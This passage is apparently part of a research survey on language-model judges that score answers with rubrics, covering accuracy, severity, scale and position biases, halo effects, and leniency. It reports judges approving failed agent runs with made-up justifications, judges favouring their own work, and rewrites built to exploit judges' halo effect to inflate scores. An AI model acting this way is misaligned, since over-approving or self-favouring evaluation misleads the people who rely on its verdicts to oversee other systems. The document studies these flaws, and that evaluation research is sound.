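With the same judge, this method got 82.8% of the RubricBench pairs right, compared with 59.0% for self-written criteria and 83.1% for human ones. On safety questions it got 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human criteria. So information about what people prefer matters more than whether a person or a model writes the criteria. The result slightly overstates the method's accuracy, though, because the training pairs came from one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the method may still have learned the habits of the same annotators.

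### When a rubric does harm

Self-written criteria gave most of the judges in the table a small gain, but other experiments found no gain or a loss. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small models to choose the better of two answers and tested them on pairs in which the worse answer was more polished. They had GPT-5 sort the self-written rubrics for 300 of these pairs into good and poor ones.

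| Judge | No rubric | Random self-written rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

A random rubric made almost no difference on average, but some rubrics helped or hurt a lot. Sorting the rubrics by quality was partly circular, because GPT-5 rated a rubric higher if it separated the right answer from the wrong one. Still, the table shows that these judges followed the rubrics, including the bad ones.

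Kawabata and Sugawara also gave the small judges rubrics written by a model four times their size. Over four benchmarks, these raised Tulu's average accuracy from 55.0% to 70.4%, while its own rubrics lowered it to 52.8%. Qwen started higher and gained less, going from 74.7% to 78.4%. The models that wrote the rubrics could see both answers, so the larger model's rubrics may have conveyed its judgment of those answers as well as its criteria.

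*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest loss of accuracy. GPT-4o chose the better of two answers to hard knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with one it had written from the question alone. On a large set of human preferences from ordinary chats, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 55.2%. Llama 3.1 405B lost at least 10 percentage points on both sets. The generic criteria in such rubrics often apply equally to both answers. If both answers pass every item, their scores tie, which may partly explain why GPT-4o did worse than guessing on the hard questions.

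Shen and colleagues derive a bound on how often a rubric picks the wrong answer, and it explains how extra criteria can hurt. Suppose each criterion votes for one of the two answers. Its edge, μ, is the share of its votes that go to the better answer minus the share that go to the worse one, so a criterion that is right 70% of the time has an edge of 0.4. In the simplest case all K criteria have the same weight and the same edge, and s² and r are again the variance of their errors and the correlation between them. The bound on mistakes then gets lower as this ratio gets higher:

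$$\frac{\mu^2 K}{s^2\,(1 + (K-1)\,r)}$$

This is μ² divided by the variance of the mean, the same quantity that limits what averaging can do for human graders. If the errors are unrelated, ten criteria give a ratio of 10μ²/s². Adding five criteria that favor the worse answer just as strongly reduces the total edge to 5μ and raises the total variance to 15s², so the ratio drops to 25μ²/15s², or about 1.7μ²/s². Two good criteria alone would give a higher ratio, 2μ²/s².

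Their remedy, which follows from the formula, has a model write criteria after seeing eight sample answers and split any criterion that more than two of the answers meet into narrower ones. The model then discards criteria that favor a weak model's answers over a strong one's, removes duplicates, and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree. With this method, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on the hard questions and 73.7% on the chats. Showing the model the sample answers without the other steps worked in only one of the four combinations of judge and dataset. Half of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may have served as a rough answer key for GPT-4o.

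### Longer instructions and separate scores

More detail in a human-written rubric does not reliably help either. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five open-weight models either the full rubric text or only keywords (the names of the traits and the scale). They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

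All five models did better with the full rubric when giving one overall grade. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, improved from 0.533 to 0.601. When the models scored several traits, keywords were better in seven of ten comparisons. On a set of learner essays with six traits, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.321 with keywords and 0.235 with the full rubric. These models are old, and a newer one may handle six long descriptions at once better. The keyword prompts already named the traits, so the experiment tests how much detail to include, not whether to include criteria.

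*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) kept the human rubric the same and varied how judges used it. For student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores was 0.443 when it gave one overall score, 0.494 when it scored traits separately, and 0.447 when it used a checklist. For summaries, scoring traits separately lowered its agreement from 0.167 to 0.088, while the checklist raised it to 0.328. GPT-4o-mini did best on the summaries with a single overall score. Splitting up a judgment, which usually helps people, did not consistently make these models more accurate.

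### Severity

Most of these studies test whether a judge ranks answers correctly, but a judge can do that and still score every answer too low. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this severity using methods from research on human examiners, and fixed the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, using the official rubric, which covers five competencies and totals 1,000 points.

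All twelve judges correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points more lenient than the human graders, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points harsher. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and are not a perfect standard, but an error in them would shift every judge's difference from the human scores equally and would not change the 219-point gap. On four sets of English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, and the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

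Correlation cannot detect any of this, because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves it unchanged. The lower scores would matter to students, though. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays in the sample were passed by the human graders but failed by one of the harsher judges. Adjusting that judge's scores using 100 human-graded essays reduced this to 10%, but it then passed another 16% that should have failed.

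Averaging repeated calls does not help much when a judge is too harsh. Sunkavalli's figures imply that a judge's score for the same essay typically varied by about 43 points from one call to the next. Averaging three calls would reduce this variation to 25 points, but a judge that scores 189 points too low would still be that harsh. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other.

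New versions of a model also changed the scores. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered them by 133 points on average, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A school that switched models between two years could mistake the difference for a change in its students. Regrading the same 20 essays with each new version would have caught four of the five shifts that Sunkavalli found. How harshly a model grades matters less when scores are only used for ranking, and correcting for it did not demonstrably change which judges agreed best with people.

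These results seem to contradict Lin, who found that the choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variation in scores. In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, it explained 16.7%, even though those judges also had a detailed official rubric. The studies used different models, and Sunkavalli's judges had to answer too briefly to reason first, but the difference more likely comes from the kind of guidance the judges had. Most of Lin's questions had an official answer to compare responses with, whereas an essay rubric describes levels of quality in words, and models differ in how good an essay must be before they give it the top level.

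### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several models helps correct one judge's errors only if the models make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three language models and two "decision models" apply the same criteria to 5,003 cases that people had already judged. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, so one might expect its errors to differ from a language model's.

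Combining the verdicts of several language model judges never reliably beat the best single judge. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For a set of assistant replies, the average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. In 84 cases chosen because a decision model called Jev had been most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

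Some of these errors are debatable. Where several people had rated a case, they had usually disagreed, so a judge that differs from the majority isn't clearly wrong. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the criteria did not mention, which judges reading the same criteria would all miss. In a set of learner essays, 36% of the human scores were at the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% of the scores from Jev or any of the language models. But the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, came close to human accuracy on those essays, which Rao and Callison-Burch cannot explain.

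### What a rubric has to add

A rubric raises accuracy when it supplies knowledge that the judge lacks or would not otherwise use. The official answers in Lin's exams supplied facts. The human criteria for the savings question reminded the judge of something it could have worked out but did not apply. A rubric that a judge writes from the question alone contains no new facts, so it can only direct the judge's attention, often to the wrong things.

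Other evidence fits this explanation. Nagl notes that model-written rubrics have fallen short of expert ones in comparisons so far, where the model had no reference solution, but in essay scoring, rubrics refined on human-graded answers matched detailed human-written ones. Hong and colleagues used 200 human-scored essays to learn how a judge's verdicts correspond to human grades. Their method also fixes the criteria and makes the judge cite evidence. With the full method, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose to 0.712, far above what it reached with the rubric alone. The graded essays contain information that is hard to put into a criterion, such as how good a typical essay scored 4 out of 6 is.

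Better models will need less help from rubrics where they can work out the answer themselves. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment in which rubrics helped only marginally and took more than eight times the computation, while models that reasoned before judging were about 10 points more accurate than those that didn't. But a model cannot work out by reasoning what a particular examiner expects or where a school sets its pass mark. On the RubricBench pairs, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 got 61.1% right without a rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself, more than 20 points below a weaker judge using human criteria.

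## Does the judge decide by the criteria it was given?

A judge can fill in a rubric to match its overall impression and still agree well with human graders, so agreement does not show whether it followed the criteria. Researchers therefore use counterfactual tests, in which they change only the answer or only the criterion and check whether the verdict changes. If an answer meets a criterion, the verdict should reverse when the answer is rewritten to violate the criterion or when the criterion itself is reversed.

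### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran both tests on HealthBench with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, as the judge. In the first test, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers for each of 500 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. In the second, Mistral-7B reversed the criterion in 1,000 conversations that already had answers from a Gemma and a Llama model. The researchers checked the answer pairs and the reversed criteria by hand.

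| Judge's two verdicts | Answer reversed | Criterion reversed (Gemma's answers) | Criterion reversed (Llama's answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed as expected | 37.7% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Changed the wrong way | 17.8% | – | – |
| "Met" both times | 21.7% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 22.7% | 82.4% | 64.7% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would make the expected change in 25% of answer pairs, so 37.7% is a poor result. The first column also implies that the judge got only about 60% of individual verdicts right, both for answers meant to meet the criterion and for those meant to violate it. The changes in the wrong direction are odd, because a judge that ignored the answers would rarely change its verdict. Some may come from faulty test items, and others from HealthBench's penalty criteria, which an answer "meets" by making a mistake.

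The results for reversed criteria look worse, but they are harder to interpret because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to say that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and the reversed version requires it to say that they do. An answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both, so a judge that marks both "not met" is right. The researchers checked that each criterion's meaning had been reversed, but that does not guarantee that every answer meets either version. The Gemma and Llama models were small, and their answers probably left out much of what the criteria asked for. The 16.8% and 32.2% figures may therefore understate how well the judge followed the criteria.

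Test items written by a model can also be faulty. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim is overstated, and had three people check every edit. Of 288 edits that a model had made to strengthen a claim, the annotators confirmed 246, so about one in seven did not have the intended effect. Even among the confirmed edits, removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time, and extending a claim to a new field changed it 44.5% of the time. Poor sensitivity is therefore not limited to one small judge, although this criterion is unusually subtle. Chen and colleagues also explain that a test should include harmless edits, because otherwise a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would look perfectly sensitive.

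There is also good evidence that criteria do influence verdicts, since poor rubrics made the small judges in Kawabata and Sugawara's experiment less accurate. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about individual criteria as often as physicians agree with one another. It could hardly do that if it were as unresponsive to criteria as Qwen2.5-7B, so the figures in the table shouldn't be applied to stronger judges.

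### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. They used about 43,000 HealthBench criteria and repeated the experiment with answers from four models. On criteria held back from training, the classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its success on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Criteria that the judge marked "not met" tended to be longer, and words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in them.

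A classifier could predict even a perfect judge's verdicts fairly well from the wording of the criteria alone, because a criterion that asks for an exact dose is harder to meet than one that asks for general advice. Bagaria and colleagues recognize this problem and added the reversal tests because of it. It would be more informative to compare the judge's verdicts with physicians' and see whether the wording of a criterion predicts the judge's mistakes. If it did, the difficulty of the criterion would not be enough to explain the result.

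### Scales and the order of options

Many rubrics describe several levels of quality and give each one a number. The numbers are only labels, so a judge that follows the descriptions should choose the same level whichever way the numbers run. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and changing nothing else in the rubric. They converted each score s on the reversed scale back to 6 − s and counted how often it matched the original score. Judges do not always give the same score twice, so the researchers also ran the original scale twice for comparison. The table shows the results for five of their seven judges on a set of 1,600 news summaries.

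| Judge | Same score, original scale twice | Same score, scale reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 gave almost the same share of matching scores after the reversal. But Gemma nearly always repeats its own scores, so the reversal must account for most of its mismatches, while many of GPT-5.4's would have occurred without it. Across five benchmarks, agreement fell by more than 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. GPT-5.4's agreement did not fall on one benchmark but fell by 15.5 points on another, which used a ten-point scale. Larger models were not necessarily better, since agreement fell more for the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 than for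 the 27-billion one on four of the five benchmarks.

The test shows that judges rely on both the written descriptions and the usual meaning of the numbers. Its figures are not error rates for ordinary grading, where high numbers do mean good work, and they count a one-point difference the same as confusing the best level with the worst. Six of the seven judges were least affected when they checked whether a summary's claims matched its source, and most affected when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a criterion is more stable when the judge can check it against a text. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because safety judgments were also strongly affected even though their criteria were fairly explicit.

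Averaging the two directions gave better agreement with human ratings than a single pass in 13 of 14 settings, though the correlation never rose by more than 0.04. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also found that when ten reasoning models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing only the scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. Design choices rarely affected accuracy in a separate task, where the models marked answers as right or wrong.

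The order of a rubric's levels should not matter either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that picking a level is like answering a multiple-choice question, where models often favor certain positions. They listed five levels in ten orders, so that each level appeared twice in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions about equally often.

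The bias persisted even when a rubric had only two levels, the closest these tests came to a yes-or-no criterion. For most judges, it was stronger with two or nine levels than with three or five. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but showing it worked examples of the two extremes reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over several random orders also helped the strongly biased judges, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

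Xu and colleagues then used the scores to choose the best of four answers to each prompt. Averaging scores over ten different orders, rather than ten runs in the usual order, changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Ties may account for more of these changes than position bias does. A judge that sees the same order each time tends to repeat the same whole-number score, so answers often tie, and averaging over different orders breaks those ties. This would explain why the winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly any position bias.

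### Several criteria in one prompt

When a judge scores all the criteria in one call, its verdict on one criterion may depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared scoring the criteria together with scoring each one separately on HealthBench, with at most ten criteria per conversation. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion both ways for only 36% of conversations, although its verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged.

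The two methods agreed on individual criteria 88.7% of the time, so the 36% makes the problem look worse than it is. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so about 30% of the time (0.887¹⁰). Whether one changed verdict in nine matters depends on what the score is for. The researchers also trained judges to match their own separate verdicts, which made the smaller models more consistent on HealthBench but did not help Qwen3-32B.

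The order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues asked six judges to score four or six criteria at once and rotated the list. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended on its position. A criterion's average score typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale between its best and worst positions, and by at most 0.8.

Such effects do not necessarily make the joint verdicts less accurate overall. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their language model judges on nine sets of human-graded work, judging the criteria together and in separate calls, and reached the same main conclusions about accuracy and shared errors. Separate calls prevent other criteria from interfering with a verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong.

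### Measuring the halo effect

A common reason for judging criteria separately is the halo effect, in which the score for one criterion influences the score for another. Thorndike found it in army officers' ratings. It is hard to measure because students who write well often argue well too, so their scores for grammar and argument can correlate without any halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. These differences, called residuals, correlate if a judge that gives an essay a higher score than expected for grammar also tends to do so for argument. Sunkavalli uses their average correlation as the measure of halo.

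On the Brazilian essays, this correlation averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli used two sets of English essays to calculate it for trained human raters. It was between 0.00 and 0.07 for the raters of one set, 0.26 for those of the other, and 0.15 when pooled. This suggested that models had a stronger halo effect than people, but the comparison involved different essays, criteria and languages.

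Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and fitted one statistical model to all the scores. This reversed the result, with the median judge's correlation now lower than both human raters' on each set. It was 0.19 on the first set, where the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the second, where they had 0.53 and 0.59. The human scores had not changed, but their correlations rose sharply because the statistical model now included the judges' scores. Because the measure depends so much on whose scores are included, it cannot settle the question. Sunkavalli considers the question open, and notes that the second check might never have happened if the first comparison had come out differently.

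The effect of separate calls is clearer because that experiment compared the same judges on the same essays. Scoring each of the five competencies in its own call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. If we use these correlations as r in the formula for averaging errors, the variance of a five-criterion average falls by about a quarter, from 0.45s² to 0.33s². This estimate is rough because residuals also contain real differences between essays. Less halo also does not guarantee better scores, as the mixed results of Hong and colleagues showed.

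### Entangled and incomplete criteria

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could exploit the halo effect, which they call criteria entanglement. They had a model rewrite answers so that strength on some criteria might raise the scores on others, then counted how often the score rose by a set amount. For creative writing, it did so for an average of 28% of rewritten answers across five judges, compared with 11% of unaltered ones. Rewrites that exploited qualities the rubric did not mention succeeded 21% of the time.

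For role-play dialogues, where the judges scored each dimension separately by deducting points for specific faults, the two rates were 18% and 17%, compared with 12% for unaltered dialogues. The rewriting was supposed to preserve the meaning of the answers, but it may have improved some of them, which would inflate the rates. The second kind of success also reflects gaps in the rubric, like those Farrow and colleagues exposed, more than the judges' failure to follow it.

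Li and colleagues also found a drawback to judging dimensions separately. They gave judges dialogues with up to 20 known faults. When a judge assessed all the dimensions at once, it never found more than about 15, however many there were. Separate assessments removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none, perhaps because asking a judge about only one kind of fault makes it too likely to report it.

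### From criterion scores to an overall verdict

Some benchmarks ask the judge for criterion scores and then for an overall verdict, instead of adding up the scores with a formula. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how closely the two are connected on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall preference. The researchers fitted the overall verdict o to the five criterion scores f:

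$$o = b_0 + b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 + b_3 f_3 + b_4 f_4 + b_5 f_5 + e$$

The weights b are the same for every question, and e is whatever the criterion scores don't explain. Allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria improved the fit by only a few percentage points. The unexplained share of the variation in verdicts was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For QwQ-32B, it was 51.9% with reasoning and about 60% without. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 70.8% with reasoning and 87.4% to 90.5% without.

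The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question, so not all of this is a failure to follow the rubric. A judge might reasonably weigh correctness more for a mathematics problem and style more for a poem, and a formula with fixed weights would leave the difference unexplained. But when human assessors change the weights from case to case, they mostly add inconsistency. The models are old, and scores and verdicts may be more closely related in newer ones.

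Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, meaning that different criteria produced nearly the same ranking. They see this as a failure to distinguish the criteria, which may be partly right. But a stronger model usually gives answers that are both more correct and more complete, and as with the essays, raw correlations cannot separate this from a halo effect.

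Using a program to add up the criterion scores removes the gap that Feuer and colleagues measured, because the total then depends only on those scores. But this cannot show whether the judge based each score on the corresponding criterion.

### What an explanation is evidence of

Judges often write a short explanation for each criterion. If a judge marks a criterion as met because the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, a reader can look for that advice. Finding it gives the verdict some support, while its absence reveals a mistake that a bare score would have hidden. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this support by having a second model check whether each explanation justifies its verdict.

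A convincing explanation is not evidence that the stated reason produced the verdict. A judge could mark the criterion as met because the answer sounds confident, then look for a supporting sentence, such as the one about the ambulance, when it has to give a reason. Removing only that sentence and asking again tests this. If the verdict stays the same and nothing else in the answer meets the criterion, the explanation did not describe what the judge was relying on. If the judge is applying the criterion, rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.

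Repeating this over many answers shows how often the judge responds to a criterion, but people still have to confirm which verdicts are right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting, for each criterion, how often the judge wrongly accepts an answer and how often it wrongly rejects one. Reliability coefficients reveal less about the judge because, as in Lin's experiment, they also depend on how much the graded answers differ.

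## Do criteria stop a judge from approving too readily or favouring its own work?

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues measured how much experts favor the side that hired them when they score a case with a structured instrument. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from the same files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The pressure was mild. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each group heard a supposed attorney for its side talk for about 15 minutes, and only four experts guessed that the case was a sham.

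The experts scored offenders with two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has them rate traits such as callousness, for a total of up to 40 points. The Static-99R relies mostly on facts in the file, such as age and earlier convictions. On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored the same offenders about 3 points higher than the defense's experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Measurement error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. Static-99R scores differed in the same direction, but by less. The two instruments differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive evidence that checkable items protect against bias. It fits Quinn's experiment, in which teachers showed racial bias on a vague scale but not on a specific one.

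The gap is wider in real trials. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports that prosecution experts gave average PCL-R scores of about 24, while defense experts gave the same offenders about 18. Attorneys probably widen the gap by choosing experts who already lean their way, which Murrie's random assignment ruled out. Good intentions don't seem to reduce the bias much. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes follow-up surveys in which experts knew about the bias in general but often did not think it applied to them.

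More procedure doesn't necessarily help either. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 people with some training in credibility assessment, over half of them students, reviewed a child abuse case for the prosecution, the defense or the court. Half the participants filled in a matrix comparing each piece of evidence with each hypothesis. Participants on the defense side put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than those on the prosecution side, and the matrix made no significant difference. However, the experiment was not a demanding test of the matrix because the bias was weak to begin with, and overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly by side.

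### Three biases with different tests

Agreement bias, sycophancy and self-preference can all lead a judge to mark a criterion as met when it isn't, but they need different tests. To test for agreement bias, researchers show the judge work known to be bad. For sycophancy, they add or remove the user's opinion and see whether the verdict changes. For self-preference, they compare the judge's mistakes about its own work with its mistakes about other models' work.

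Murrie's experts come closest to sycophancy, because someone had told them which result was welcome. They were not lenient in general, so we can learn little from them about agreement bias, which is the best studied of the three in model judges.

### Approving failed work

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied agreement bias in judges of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing. They collected about 1,300 agent runs from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has tasks on simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum websites, and OSWorld has tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The researchers corrected clear errors in VisualWebArena's human-written scoring scripts, then used the scripts from both benchmarks to determine whether each run had succeeded. They tested judges from more than 13 model families and tried 28 scoring templates.

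In one run, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, added the first result to the cart, and never sorted by price or checked out. The judge approved the run and wrote a justification.

The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash judged VisualWebArena runs correctly under different methods. The failure detection rate is the share of failed runs that the judge marked as failed.

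| Method | Good runs approved | Failure detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 47% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, "success" or "failure" only | 90% | 36% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several verdicts | 92% | 48% |
| Task criteria supplied | 83% | 53% |
| Built-in reasoning mode | 90% | 55% |
| Judge writes the standard first | 84% | 71% |

Supplying criteria raised the share of failed runs the judge caught by six points, but lowered the share of good runs it approved by seven. The average of the two rates hardly changed, from 68.5% to 68%. Approving runs at random would give 50%. The criteria made the judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad. When the judge wrote down the standard first, the average rose to 77.5%.

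This comparison may be unfair to the criteria, which came from an earlier team's method that let the judge answer only "success" or "failure". If Andrade and colleagues kept that restriction, the second row is the right baseline, and the criteria raised failure detection from 36% to 53%.

The second row matters for rubrics because most of them use this kind of two-way verdict. When the judge could also answer "partial success", which the researchers counted as failure, it caught 11 percentage points more of the failed runs. The third option let it withhold full approval without calling the run a failure. These verdicts were about whole runs, so a narrow yes-or-no criterion may not have the same problem.

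Asking the judge the same question repeatedly helped little. On failed VisualWebArena runs, a single verdict was right about 48% of the time, so a majority of verdicts is no more likely to be right than wrong.

### Writing the standard before seeing the work

In Andrade and colleagues' two-step method, the judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful run would involve. It then receives the whole run along with its own description and gives a verdict. For the shopping task, a sensible description would mention comparing prices, which would give the judge a reason to notice that the agent never compared them.

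The timing of the description may matter because a judge that has already seen the run tends to build its reasoning around what the agent did. In an extreme case, a judge approved an answer that nothing in the run supported. A description written beforehand can't adapt to the run. Andrade and colleagues believe the models already have information about what good behavior looks like but fail to use it once they are given the run.

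The increase from 47% to 71% does not prove that timing is the cause, because ordinary step-by-step reasoning does not ask the judge to write out a standard at all. A better comparison would be a judge that wrote the same kind of standard after watching the run.

This worked well, yet on RubricBench, where judges also wrote their own criteria before seeing the answers, most judges gained only a few points. The most likely explanation is that RubricBench judges chose between two answers. A judge that is too generous to both can still pick the better one, so reducing its generosity helps little. When a judge has to pass or fail a single run, generosity directly causes errors. Models may also know more about how to shop online than about which criteria people would apply to an open question.

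Writing the standard first lowered approval of good runs from 90% to 84%. Some of this drop is debatable, because the scripts passed agents that bought the first search result if it happened to be the cheapest, while the two-step judge rejected them for not checking that it was.

Stronger judges miss fewer failures. Averaged over the two benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% of failures normally and 76% with the two-step method. GPT-5 detected 78% normally and 87% with the two-step method, while its approval rate for good runs fell only from 86% to 85%. Even with that method, it missed about one failure in eight. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer judges may well do better. But judges in these experiments were also more lenient toward stronger agents, so better judges won't necessarily solve the problem if the agents they supervise improve just as fast.

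Over-approval also makes a judge's feedback less useful. When an ordinary judge gave an agent feedback during VisualWebArena tasks, the agent's success rate rose only from 45% to 46%, because the judge rarely objected when something had gone wrong. Feedback from the two-step judge raised it to 54%. In a simulated robot task, the ordinary judge reduced the success rate from 24% to 16%, while the two-step judge increased it to 32%.

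### High accuracy with little detection

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found an even more lopsided pattern in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

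This is hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A program that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. A judge that recognizes 96% of valid and 25% of invalid feedback is right 0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 25%, or about 91% of the time, which is worse than approving everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognized only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy works out to about 82%, so anyone choosing a judge by accuracy would pass over the one that caught the most errors.

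A majority vote of all fourteen judges detected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues also tested a "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four judges object. It detected 30.9% of invalid feedback and approved 95.5% of valid feedback. The improvement is modest because often hardly any judges noticed the error.

They also corrected for the bias statistically. Suppose a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge approves a share a of valid feedback and detects a share d of invalid feedback. The share P that the judge approves overall is then

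$$P = g\,a + (1-g)(1-d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{P-(1-d)}{a+d-1}$$

With a = 0.96 and d = 0.25, the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in P becomes an error of nearly five points in g. This makes the correction fragile for a single lenient judge. Jain and colleagues fitted all the judges together, using human labels for five models, and their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points. But the correction only works for averages and can't identify which pieces of feedback were wrong, so it wouldn't help someone who needs a reliable verdict on each answer.

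*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared different sets of criteria, which the experiment did not, and found that the rubric's content affected how strict the verdicts were more than the choice of judge model did. So a demanding rubric can make a judge approve less often, and one that rewards agreement can make it approve more often. But strictness alone is a poor goal, because a judge can detect 100% of failures by rejecting everything.

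### Favoring its own work

Specific criteria might prevent self-preference because they leave less room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, so the correct verdict was always known. Some came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where each criterion was a test and the judge had to work out whether the code would pass it.

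Their measure takes the criteria that an answer truly fails and counts how often the judge marks them as met:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of failures wrongly passed in the judge's own work}}{\text{average share wrongly passed in unrelated models' work}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient with every model gets a ratio of 1. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated. The table shows six of the twelve judges.

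| Judge | Accuracy, code | Ratio, code | Ratio, instructions | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
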